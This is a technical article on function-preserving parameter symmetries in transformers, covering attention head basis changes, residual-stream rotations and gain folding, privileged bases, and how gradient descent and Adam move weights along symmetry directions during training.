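Some changes that RoPE rules out as exact symmetries still have little effect in practice. In a head of width 128, the slowest plane turns by less than one degree over 100 tokens, so a stretch within that plane barely changes the function on short texts.

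### Heads that share keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several heads share key and value matrices but have their own query and output matrices, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. Because of this sharing, the heads in a group cannot change their key or value bases independently. If S changes the basis of the shared key matrix, the query matrix of every head in the group must change to compensate for S. If T changes the basis of the shared value matrix, the output matrix of every head in the group must include T⁻¹.

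Morrow analyzes the query-key side of attention in Llama-2-70B, which has 64 heads of width 128 in each layer, split into 8 groups. The table gives the number of free dimensions per layer for that design and for variants without RoPE or without grouping.

| Layer design | Query-key | Value-output |
|---|---|---|
| 64 separate heads, no RoPE | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 64 separate heads, RoPE | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
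| 8 groups, no RoPE | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| 8 groups, RoPE (Llama-2-70B) | 1,024 | 131,072 |

More than 99% of the remaining freedom is thus on the value-output side. In such a model, the raw value and output matrices have the most room to differ without changing what the model computes. Comparing each head's OV product instead avoids this problem, just as it does without RoPE. Comparing query and key matrices directly can also mislead, since one can still double a group's queries and halve its keys without changing the output.

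Grouping also restricts how heads can be reordered. One can reorder the heads within a group or reorder whole groups, but cannot move a head to a group with different keys. For 8 groups of 8 heads, this leaves about 2.8 × 10^41 orderings, compared with 1.3 × 10^89 for 64 separate heads.

### When two attention layers compute the same function

Completeness theorems like those for tanh networks also exist for attention. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved one for attention without RoPE. Suppose two layers with the same number and width of heads give the same output on every input sequence of every length. Then one can turn the first layer into the second by reordering its heads and choosing an invertible S and T for each head. The theorem has two main conditions:

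- Every QK product and every OV product has rank D, the highest rank that a head of width D allows.
- No two heads in the same layer have the same QK product.

Both conditions exclude the attention counterpart of spare hidden units. If a row of W_K is zero, the rank condition fails, and the matching row of W_Q can take any value because it is only multiplied by zeros. If two heads have the same QK product, they have the same attention weights, so only the sum of their OV products matters, and that sum can be split between the heads in different ways.

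Tran and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding theorem for RoPE. If two layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and can differ only by a reordering of the heads, an invertible T for each head, and an S made of one scaling and one rotation per plane. The theorem requires that all four matrices of each head have rank D, that every A_r be nonzero, and that no two heads in a layer have the same family of A_r.

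Randomly drawn weights meet these conditions with probability one, but that does not guarantee that trained weights do. Morrow tracked the smallest eigenvalues of the query and key matrices (each multiplied by its own transpose) in small models over 5,000 training steps and saw no collapse in rank. However, the measure was the sum of the two eigenvalues, which would reach zero only if both matrices lost rank. Computing the ranks directly is safer for a particular model.

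The first step in the proof for RoPE is to subtract one layer from the other, which gives a single larger layer that contains the heads of both and always outputs zero. The next step is to find when attention heads can cancel one another. Multiplying out the softmax denominators turns the equation into a sum of exponentials that equals zero, where each exponential has a polynomial exponent and a polynomial coefficient. Exponentials cannot cancel if their exponents differ by more than a constant. For example, a·eˣ + b·e²ˣ is zero for every x only if a and b are both zero. Grouping the terms by exponent and working through the combinations shows that heads with different A_r families cannot cancel unless their OV products are zero. Each head in the first layer must therefore match a head in the second with the same family and the same OV product.

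The last step is to recover the individual matrices. If two pairs of matrices of rank D have the same product, an invertible D × D matrix, which is T, and its inverse convert one pair into the other. For queries and keys, the same argument applies within each plane. Because of the Dᵢ, the matrix for each plane must also commute with a quarter turn, so it can only scale and rotate the plane.

In grouped-query layers, some heads hold identical copies of the key and value matrices. If two heads share a full-rank key matrix both before and after a change of basis, the change must use the same S for both, because two different matrices would produce different new keys.

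These theorems concern a single attention layer that can receive any vectors as input, but inside a network the possible inputs are more limited. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before each attention layer, which subtracts the mean from each vector's coordinates so that they sum to zero. (One can fold the gain and bias that follow into the head's weights.) Adding the same number to every entry in a row of W_K then changes no key, although it generally changes the QK product. Two heads in GPT-2 can therefore have different QK products and still compute the same function.

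The theorems also leave out the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. Without RoPE, this makes no difference. The last token of a sequence attends to every token with or without the mask, and its output doesn't depend on the order of the others. So if two sets of weights give the same output at the last token of every sequence, they give the same output at every token. This argument fails with RoPE, because reordering tokens changes their offsets.

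For a whole transformer block, the 2024 paper by Tran and colleagues combines the head symmetries with permutations, but it doesn't show that this list of symmetries is complete. The larger gap is in deep models. The 2026 paper by Tran and colleagues reports that no complete account is known of the symmetries that act across layers, such as rotations of the residual stream.

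## Rotating the residual stream

Hidden units and attention heads each belong to one layer, so one can rewrite their weights without changing the rest of the model. The residual stream runs through every layer, so changing its coordinates requires changing every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. However, the coordinate change can be much more general, such as a rotation of the whole stream, if the normalization layers allow it.

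In most current transformers, a block (an attention layer or an MLP) reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its result to the original. If h is the stream's vector for one token, the block replaces it with

h + W_out σ(W_in N(h) + b_in) + b_out.

Here N is the normalization, W_in is the matrix that reads from the stream, and W_out is the matrix that writes to it. In an MLP, σ is the nonlinear function. In attention, W_in stacks the query, key and value matrices, and σ stands for everything the heads do with the results, including using information from other tokens.

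### One rotation for the whole model

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Without the learned gains, and for a stream of width E, this is

N(h) = h / √((h₁² + … + h_E²)/E).

A square matrix U is orthogonal if UᵀU = I. Orthogonal matrices are the rotations and reflections, and they preserve length because |Uh|² = hᵀUᵀUh = hᵀh. The denominator depends on h only through its length, so it is the same for Uh as for h, and therefore

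N(Uh) = U N(h).

For example, (1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so N leaves it unchanged. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0, 1.41), which also has a root mean square of 1. Rotating before or after the normalization gives the same vector, which was not true of ReLU.

A matrix that changes lengths would not work. Doubling the first coordinate turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), which N shrinks to about (1.26, 0.63). Halving the first coordinate to undo the doubling then gives (0.63, 0.63) instead of (1, 1). The size of the error depends on h, so no fixed change to the weights can correct it.

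To rotate the stream of a whole model, one changes the weights as follows:

| Part of the model | Relation to the stream | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | Write | Each vector e becomes Ue |
| Query, key, value and MLP input matrices | Read | W becomes WUᵀ |
| Biases of those matrices | None | No change |
| Attention output and MLP output matrices | Write | W becomes UW |
| Biases of those matrices | Write | b becomes Ub |
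| Unembedding matrix | Read | W becomes WUᵀ |

The unembedding matrix turns the final stream vector into one score, or logit, for each possible next token.

With these changes, the stream starts at Uh instead of h, and the first block normalizes it to U N(h). The reading matrix then computes W_inUᵀU N(h), which equals W_in N(h). Everything inside the block is therefore unchanged, including the attention weights and the activation of every hidden unit. The writing matrix multiplies the block's result by U, so the new stream vector is U times the old one, and the same argument applies to the next block. At the end, the unembedding matrix cancels U, so the logits are unchanged. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* and called the property computational invariance.

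The rotation is independent of the hidden-unit symmetries, since it mixes the columns of an MLP's input matrix, while reordering the units moves its rows. The rotation also changes the QK and OV products of attention heads. W_QᵀW_K becomes U W_QᵀW_K Uᵀ, and W_O W_V becomes U W_O W_V Uᵀ. Two models whose streams differ by a rotation will therefore appear to have different heads, even when compared by these products.

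A rotation in E dimensions has E(E − 1)/2 free angles. Llama-2-70B's residual stream has width 8,192, so a rotation of it has about 33.6 million. The value-output changes of basis in the model's 80 layers have about 10.5 million free parameters in total.

Li and Shen also scale the whole stream by a positive number g. They multiply the embeddings and writing matrices by g, and the reading matrices don't need to change, because normalization removes the factor. In practice, scaling is slightly less exact than rotation, because implementations of normalization add a small constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. That constant would have to be multiplied by g² to keep the function exactly the same.

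Theus and colleagues observe that the matrix doesn't have to be square, because a tall matrix U with orthonormal columns still satisfies UᵀU = I. Such a matrix can map a stream of width N into a wider one of width M. The root mean square then averages over M coordinates instead of N, so the reading matrices must also be multiplied by √(N/M). Two models can therefore compute the same function even if their streams have different widths.

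A standard transformer does not allow a different rotation for each layer. A direct connection with no weights carries the stream past each block, so a vector that enters in one rotated basis leaves in the same one. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues wanted separate rotations because the main directions of variation differed from block to block. They had to insert an extra E × E matrix into each direct connection to convert between bases, which makes the result a different architecture.

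### Folding gains and removing the mean

In practice, normalization layers include gains, and LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Either operation can keep a rotation from preserving the network's function, but one can remove both before rotating without changing that function.

Let Γ be the diagonal matrix with a layer's gains γ₁, …, γ_E on its diagonal. A reading matrix W receives Γ N(h), and

W(Γ N(h)) = (WΓ) N(h).

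So one can multiply column j of W by γ_j and set every gain to 1. Every matrix that takes its input from the same normalization layer needs this change. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) combines this folding with the rotation in a single step, which replaces W with WΓUᵀ in the notation used here.

Gain folding works only when the block reads a normalized copy of the stream. In BERT, an older language model, the normalized vector continues along the stream, so the gains also act on the direct connection and cannot be folded into the next reading matrix.

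Gain folding is also a parameter symmetry. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column in every matrix that takes the scaled value as input leaves the network's function unchanged. A finding that fine-tuning doubled a particular gain is therefore incomplete unless those columns are checked too.

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm's mean subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. For example, LayerNorm turns (1, 1) into zero. Rotating that vector by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), and subtracting the mean then gives (−0.71, 0.71). No later matrix can recover the original result, because vectors that LayerNorm erased in the original network now affect the output.

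The remedy is to subtract the mean earlier. Let M = I − 11ᵀ/E, where 1 is the vector of all ones, so that Mh is h with its mean removed. We replace each embedding e with Me, each writing matrix W with MW and each output bias b with Mb. A sum of vectors with mean zero also has mean zero, so the stream's mean is now zero everywhere. LayerNorm's mean subtraction then has no effect, and apart from its gains and bias, LayerNorm is identical to RMSNorm. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) shows that the stream keeps a mean of zero only if the initial vector and the output of every block are centred.

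When a matrix W multiplies LayerNorm's output, LayerNorm's bias β adds a constant Wβ to the result. We can move this constant into the bias that follows W. GPT-2's unembedding matrix has no bias, so this step requires adding one. Many models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. A rotation keeps the two equal, but folding the final LayerNorm's gains into the unembedding changes only that matrix, so the prepared model must store both separately.

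LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each stream vector, which allows another kind of weight change that leaves the function the same. In a model like GPT-2, one can add the same number to every entry in a column of a matrix that writes to the stream, with a different number for each column, and every LayerNorm will remove the change. The MLP output matrix in each block of the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 columns, so its weights can change in 3,072 independent directions of this kind. Such changes can also alter the angles between stream vectors. Adding 1,000 to every coordinate of every token embedding would make all the stream vectors nearly parallel, although in exact arithmetic the outputs would stay the same. Anyone who compares the streams of LayerNorm models should therefore subtract each vector's mean first.

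Both preparations and the rotation preserve the function exactly, but compression applied afterwards can work far better in one basis than in another. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues rotated the stream so that its coordinates were its principal components, then deleted the components along which the activations varied least. Cutting the width of Llama-2-70B's stream by 25% in this way raised the model's perplexity from 3.32 to 4.60. When they instead deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norms, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions.

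Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues rotated the stream to reduce rounding error. They used randomized Hadamard matrices, which are orthogonal matrices whose entries all have the same absolute value. These matrices spread a large coordinate evenly across all the coordinates. The four-dimensional version can turn (20, 0, 0, 0) into (10, 10, 10, 10), which needs half the range to store. With this and further rotations inside the blocks, rounding Llama-2-70B to 4 bits raised its perplexity by at most 0.47. Bento and Seabra survey later methods that learn the rotation instead of drawing it at random.

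### When the gains stay where they are

Keeping the gains in their own layers rules out most rotations. Someone may want to keep them there to compare two models in their published form, or to move a list of important coordinates from one model to the other.

With gains, a rotated model needs a new gain matrix Γ′ that gives Γ′U N(h) = UΓ N(h) for every h, which means that Γ′ = UΓUᵀ. Suppose that the stream has two coordinates with gains 1 and 2, and that U is a rotation by 45 degrees. Then UΓUᵀ is

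| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Row 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

RMSNorm stores one multiplier per coordinate, so it cannot store the two entries of −0.5. Keeping the old gains gives the wrong result. For example, the vector (1, 1) normalizes to itself. Applying the gains gives (1, 2), and then rotating gives about (−0.71, 2.12). Rotating first and then applying the gains gives about (0, 2.83).

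A rotation by 90 degrees does work. It sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and the new gain matrix is diagonal, with entries 2 and 1. This rotation only swaps the two coordinates and changes the sign of one, so it is a signed permutation.

Sweeney proved in 2026 that this holds in general. Signed permutations are always compatible with RMSNorm, and each gain moves with its coordinate and keeps its sign. If every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one normalization layer, no other orthogonal matrix keeps all the gain matrices diagonal.

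If Γ′ is diagonal, then Γ′U = UΓ means that γ′ᵢUᵢⱼ = Uᵢⱼγⱼ for every entry of U, so the new gain γ′ᵢ must equal the old gain γⱼ wherever Uᵢⱼ is not zero. If row i of U had two nonzero entries, in columns j and k, then γⱼ and γₖ would have to be equal in every normalization layer, which the condition excludes. Each row therefore has a single nonzero entry, and since U is orthogonal, that entry is 1 or −1.

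Trained models appear to meet the condition. Sweeney checked the gains of five public checkpoints and found many ties within single layers. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, 345 of the 2,048 coordinates had exactly the same gain. But none of the five checkpoints had a pair of coordinates that was tied in every normalization layer. If a group of coordinates did have equal gains in every layer, one could still rotate them among themselves.

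LayerNorm allows fewer signed permutations than RMSNorm because flipping individual signs changes the mean. For example, subtracting the mean from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and then flipping the second sign gives (1, 1). Flipping the second sign first gives (3, −1), and then subtracting the mean gives (2, −2). Flipping every sign preserves the network's function if LayerNorm's bias and the output biases also change sign. Sweeney's theorem for LayerNorm therefore allows any reordering of the coordinates, with or without a global sign flip. In a stream of width 4,096, each ordering allows 2^4096, or about 10^1233, sign patterns with RMSNorm but only two with LayerNorm.

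The table gives the results of Sweeney's relabelling check for each of the seven models, with the two deliberately faulty relabellings in the last rows.

| Model | Normalization | Transformation | Largest change in a logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 0.000101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 0.000074 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 0.000128 |
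| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 0.000086 |
| T5-small | RMSNorm variant | Signed permutation | 0.000076 |
| BERT-base | LayerNorm | Permutation | 0.000023 |
| ViT-B/16 | LayerNorm | Permutation | 0.000004 |
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | Independent sign flips | 105.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B with added output biases | RMSNorm | Biases left unchanged | 10.1 |

Each check used only five short prompts or five random images. That is enough to catch a mistake in the code, and the algebra covers all other inputs.

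The theorem still allows a fully rotated copy. Folding the gains sets each of them to 1, which is a valid choice of weights in the same architecture, and rotating the folded model then preserves its function. The theorem describes which changes of coordinates keep the gains in use and the individual axes intact. It doesn't rule out function-preserving changes other than a single orthogonal change of the stream's coordinates.

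### Preferred axes in trained models

Once the gains are folded, the architecture has no preferred set of axes. If training did not favour particular axes either, each feature would point in an arbitrary direction and spread over many coordinates.

Tim Dettmers observed, however, that a few coordinates in large trained transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) followed up on this in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at some point in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A basis is privileged if its axes stand out in this way, carrying information more often than random directions do.

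To avoid relying on a threshold, Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a normal distribution, so features in random directions should give a kurtosis of about 3. But if 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and a single one has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and applying a fixed random rotation to the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3.

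LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the preference for certain axes, since it is the one standard operation in a transformer that treats the stream's axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates and trained a new model. The new model performed as well as the original and had, if anything, more extreme values. When they rotated its trained weights, the average loss rose very slightly from about 3.02, by much less than it varied between random seeds. So the preference for certain axes exists even where a rotation has practically no effect on performance.

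In two further training runs, Elhage and colleagues placed fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. Both models trained about as well as the baseline. When all layers shared one rotation, kurtosis in the stream fell to about 3, but once the vectors were rotated back for the layers to read, their values were as extreme as the baseline's. When every point had a different rotation, only slight traces of the extreme values remained. The extreme values therefore seem to require many layers to work in the same basis, and the model can perform well without them.

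This points to the training process, and Elhage and colleagues provisionally identified Adam, the usual optimizer, as the cause. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so it treats the stored axes differently from other axes. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) also treats Adam's updates as dependent on the choice of axes.

The individual axes of a trained model can thus be special even though its function does not depend on them. An outlier coordinate is evidence about how training arranged the weights. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a rotated copy has the same large activations along the corresponding direction, but that direction no longer lies along an axis. Someone who searched the copy for outlier coordinates could find none and wrongly conclude that the mechanism behind the original outliers had disappeared.

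### Findings about single coordinates

A finding about one coordinate of the residual stream does not carry over to the coordinate with the same number in a copy of the model. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 of the model is the negative of coordinate 203 in the copy, so increasing the first corresponds to decreasing the second.

Sweeney tested how this affects common methods. One test used steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to push a model toward a behaviour. These vectors pushed TinyLlama toward positive sentiment, sycophancy or refusal. Applying a signed permutation to both the model and the vectors changed the steering effects by less than 0.00003 on average. But the lists of the ten largest coordinates before and after the permutation shared only 0 to 0.05 entries on average, depending on the behaviour. Two random lists of ten from 2,048 coordinates would share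 about 0.05. For four language models and their permuted copies, Sweeney also listed the ten coordinates that contributed most to an output according to a gradient-based score. Each model's list had no entries in common with its copy's list, but translating the coordinates back restored all ten.

After a general rotation, a single coordinate of the original stream no longer corresponds to a single coordinate of the copy. Setting the first coordinate of (1, 1) to zero gives (0, 1). In the copy rotated by 45 degrees, the vector is (0, 1.41), and its first coordinate is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. The equivalent edit produces (−0.71, 0.71), which changes both coordinates. In a stream of width 4,096, the equivalent of an edit to one coordinate usually changes nearly all of them. Sweeney proved that only signed permutations turn every edit of a few coordinates into an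 edit of equally few.

A result about a single coordinate is therefore about one checkpoint's stored weights. It can be compared across copies if it is restated in terms of a direction, which any known rotation carries over exactly. Coordinate 17 becomes the direction e₁₇, a vector with a 1 in place 17 and zeros elsewhere, and its counterpart in the rotated copy is Ue₁₇. Claims that a feature is sparse, meaning it uses few coordinates of the stream, do not carry over because sparsity depends on the axes.

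Before comparing a base model and its fine-tune by coordinate number, one can check for signs that the residual stream has been rotated. Normalization gains that all equal exactly 1 suggest folding, and a stream kurtosis near 3 in the fine-tune suggests a rotation if the base model's is much higher. Neither check would detect a signed permutation, which keeps the gains' values and hardly changes the kurtosis. However, it would reorder the gains in every normalization layer in the same way, which a comparison with the base model's gains should reveal.

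## How training moves weights along symmetry directions

Part of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's could have no effect on what the model computes. How large that part can be depends on how training updates the weights. Reordering hidden units or flipping their signs gives a separate set of weights that computes the same function, but small training steps would normally reach it only by passing through weights that compute other functions. Continuous symmetries are a greater concern, because any step can move the weights slightly in a direction that leaves the function unchanged. Plain gradient descent hardly moves the weights in these directions, but the Adam optimizer moves them more.

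### The gradient is perpendicular to the orbit

The loss gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and gradient descent moves every weight in the opposite direction. Moving along an orbit doesn't change the function, so it doesn't change the loss either. If t is the direction in which the orbit leaves the current weights θ, then

∇L(θ) · t = 0.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) works out this condition for several common types of layer. The condition holds for the loss on each training example, so the gradient from a random batch is also perpendicular to the orbit.

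For example, a network with one ReLU unit might compute v · ReLU(ux), where u and v are positive. If its only training example has input 1 and target 3, and the loss is ½(uv − 3)², then at u = 2 and v = 1 the output is 2 and the gradient is (−1, −2). Rescaling the unit by c changes the weights to (2c, 1/c). As c increases from 1, the weights initially move from (2, 1) in the direction (2, −1). The dot product of this direction and the gradient is −2 + 2 = 0, so the two are perpendicular.

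### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a ReLU unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a, the rescaling direction is (w, b, −a), so

w · ∇_w L + b · ∂L/∂b − a · ∇_a L = 0.

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. The left side, multiplied by −2, is therefore the rate of change of

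|w|² + b² − |a|²,

and this quantity, the unit's imbalance, stays constant throughout training. The weights themselves can still change a great deal.

Scaling a unit up always raises its imbalance, so no two rescalings of a unit have the same imbalance. The first unit of network A, (1, 0, 2), has an imbalance of −3, while the first unit of network B, (−4, 4, 0.75), has one of about 31.4. Gradient flow starting at A can therefore never reach B, although the two networks compute the same function.

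The same derivation applies to other continuous symmetries:

| Part of the model | Change that preserves the function | Quantity that gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU unit | Rescaling value and outgoing weights | Squared norm of value weights minus that of outgoing weights |
| RMSNorm gain | Rescaling the gain and the columns that read it | Squared gain minus squared norm of those columns |
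| Attention head without RoPE | Change of query-key basis | W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ |
| Any attention head with its own values | Change of value-output basis | W_VW_Vᵀ − W_OᵀW_O |

GELU units have no continuous rescaling, so they have no such conservation law.

For queries and keys, let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to the QK product W_QᵀW_K. By the chain rule, the gradient is W_KGᵀ for the query matrix and W_QG for the key matrix. Under gradient flow, W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ then both change at the rate

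−(W_QGW_Kᵀ + W_KGᵀW_Qᵀ),

so their difference stays constant. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that a single-head attention layer with full-rank weights has no conservation laws beyond this one, its value-output counterpart and functions of the two. The laws also hold for each head of a multi-head layer, but whether such layers have others is an open question. Their analysis leaves out normalization layers.

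In the smallest GPT-2, each head's conserved query-key matrix is symmetric and has 2,080 independent numbers, while the change of basis has 4,096 free directions. The other 2,016 directions rotate queries and keys together. The gradient has no component along these directions either, but they have no corresponding conserved numbers. With RoPE, the argument gives one conserved number per plane, the squared norm of its query rows minus that of its key rows.

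### Finite steps, noise and weight decay

Real training takes steps of finite size. After one gradient descent step with learning rate η, a ReLU unit's imbalance has changed by exactly

η² (|∇_w L|² + (∂L/∂b)² − |∇_a L|²).

The terms proportional to η cancel because the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit. In the small example, a step with η = 0.1 takes (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.2), and the imbalance falls from 3 to 2.97.

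Marcotte and colleagues tested this scaling by training ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 50 steps at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005, without momentum or weight decay. The drift of a conserved quantity grew with the square of the learning rate. They found the same scaling for the query-key quantity in a transformer trained on film reviews. Since the drift adds up over steps, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps roughly halves the total drift.

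In the small example, the drift shrinks the imbalance between the two weights. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the smaller weight changes more at each step, and each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²(uv − 3)². Noise from random batches keeps the gradients from vanishing, so the imbalance keeps shrinking after the average loss has stopped falling. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that for a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, the noise drives the imbalance to zero, much as weight decay would. With more weights, the norms balance only approximately. According to *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025), gradient noise generally pushes a conserved quantity toward values where the total noise is smaller.

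Large learning rates have a stronger effect. When uv = 3, the loss has a curvature of u² + v² across the valley of solutions, so the valley is narrower at unbalanced solutions. Gradient descent can settle only where the learning rate η times the curvature is at most 2. Otherwise, it bounces between the valley's sides. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) shows that this bouncing reduces the imbalance in this two-weight model. The imbalance stops shrinking when the bouncing stops, usually before the imbalance reaches zero. With η = 0.3, a stable solution can have an imbalance of at most about 2.9.

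Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is a small constant. This multiplies both squared norms, and therefore the difference between them, by the square of that factor. With λ = 0.1, weight decay alone would reduce an imbalance to about 0.25% of its initial value over 100,000 pretraining steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. Over a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at 0.00001, it would leave 99.8% of the imbalance. Weight decay can therefore largely balance the norms during pretraining, but it has little effect on their balance during a short fine-tuning run.

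Weight decay also shrinks other kinds of redundancy. Adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's output matrix shifts all its scores equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) reports that weight decay drove the component shared by all rows toward zero in five trained classifiers.

### Adam and the starting basis

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. On the first step, each weight moves by about the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss.

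In the small example, Adam turns the gradient (−1, −2) into a first step of (0.1, 0.1). This step is not perpendicular to the orbit direction (2, −1), and the imbalance rises from 3 to 3.2. The change is proportional to the learning rate, whereas for gradient descent it is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for conservation laws under a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradient. They found none for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when every matrix is a single number.

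Adam also makes the result of training depend on the basis in which the weights start. Suppose the gradient for two coordinates is (3, 1). Adam's first step is proportional to (−1, −1), and rotating this by 45 degrees gives about (0, −1.41). If the model is instead rotated before training, the gradient becomes about (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's first step is again proportional to (−1, −1). The steps differ because squaring each coordinate of the gradient and then rotating is not the same as rotating and then squaring. A signed permutation does not cause this difference, because it moves each squared gradient along with its coordinate, and squaring removes the signs.

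Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing each chosen weight matrix and adding to it the product BA of two thin, trained matrices. For any invertible matrix S, the pairs (B, A) and (BS⁻¹, SA) give the same product. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that if two full-rank starting pairs are related in this way by a rotation or reflection S, gradient descent with the same settings for every coordinate trains them to pairs that also have the same product. Under the same conditions, Adam does so only when S is a signed permutation.

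Even gradient descent gives different results after rescaling. The weights (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) both give uv = 2, but one step with η = 0.1 changes the output to 2.52 for the first pair and about 3.65 for the second. Kim derives a general formula in which rescaling by c multiplies one factor's contribution to the step by c² and divides the other's by c².

### Measurements of the drift

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested this dependence by training pairs of equivalent transformers. Each model had two layers with four heads per layer and learned addition modulo 47. Singh rotated the query and key bases of every head in one copy, so the two copies still computed the same function when training began. Singh then trained both on the same data in the same order. To measure how far tiny errors alone would separate two runs, Singh also trained a control pair that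 differed only by a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷.

After one Adam step, the logits of the rotated pair differed by about 10,000 times as much as those of the control pair. By the end of training, the rotated pair's QK products differed by 56%. Rotated pairs differed no more than control pairs when trained with gradient descent, or with Adam using one gradient scale for all weights. Adam's per-coordinate scaling is therefore the cause of the extra difference.

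The QK products differed after training, so Adam had turned a weight difference that initially had no effect on the function into a difference between the learned functions. On character-level text, averaging two such models after rotating one to match the other raised the loss by 0.052 nats (a unit of prediction error), while averaging the control pair did not raise it. Merging copies fine-tuned from the public weights of the smallest GPT-2 did not raise the loss either, so the increase in models trained from scratch does not reliably predict the effect in short fine-tuning runs. Still, fine-tuning a model and its rotated copy with Adam may not produce rotated copies of the same model, even with identical data.

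The choice of basis also affects training speed. Gong and colleagues run the optimizer in a rotated basis that they update during training. In language models with up to 8 billion active parameters, their method was 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately.

In *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, Shirodkar (2026) measured drift along the orbit. Shirodkar trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and tracked the component shared by all rows of its output matrix. Gradient descent left this component unchanged, but AdamW increased its size by a factor of 1.19 over 8,000 steps. A modified Adam that blocks movement in this direction kept the component at its starting value. The rest of the output matrix had the same final norm under AdamW and the modified Adam, which suggests that the growth had no effect on learning.

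Shirodkar ran two further 4,000-step tests on small artificial tasks, using three random seeds. In a two-layer ReLU network trained with AdamW, the logarithm of the ratio between the layers' norms changed by −0.032 on average (standard deviation 0.050). This is a drift of only about 3% in the ratio, and its direction varied between seeds. A similar measure for LayerNorm gains, combined over all channels, changed by −1.24 (standard deviation 0.41). The learning rate was 0.01, far higher than is usual for fine-tuning a language model, so these numbers do not transfer directly to that setting.

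### Splitting a weight change

A small weight change can be divided into a part along the symmetry orbit, which doesn't change the function the network computes, and a part perpendicular to the orbit. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes this division for any symmetry group.

In the two-weight model at (2, 1), the orbit direction is (2, −1), and (1, 2) is perpendicular to it. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weights by (0.03, 0.01). Projecting this change onto the two directions gives

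(0.03, 0.01) = (0.02, −0.01) + (0.01, 0.02).

The part of the change along the orbit moves the output from 2 to 1.9998, and the perpendicular part moves it from 2 to 2.0502. The two parts are equally long, so half of the squared length of the change lies along the orbit and barely affects the output. By the same calculation, 10% of the squared length of Adam's first step from (2, 1) lies along the orbit.

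For a layer of ReLU units, the calculation can be done unit by unit. The part of a change (Δw, Δb, Δa) along the orbit is (w, b, −a) multiplied by

(w · Δw + b · Δb − a · Δa) / (|w|² + b² + |a|²).

For the query and key matrices of a head without RoPE or biases, one finds the D × D matrix X that brings XW_Q and −XᵀW_K together closest to the changes in W_Q and W_K. When several symmetries affect the same weights, as changes of head basis and rescalings of normalization gains do, one has to fit them jointly to avoid counting the same change twice.

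The orbit directions should come from known symmetries, because a direction that leaves the outputs on the training data unchanged can still change the function on other inputs (*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, 2026).

The split is valid only for small changes because orbits are curved. If the change in the example were 100 times as large, its supposedly empty part would be (2, −1). Adding this to (2, 1) gives (4, 0), which makes the network output zero. Moving from (2, 1) to (4, 0.5) preserves the function exactly, but the split assigns about 5% of the change's squared length to the perpendicular part.

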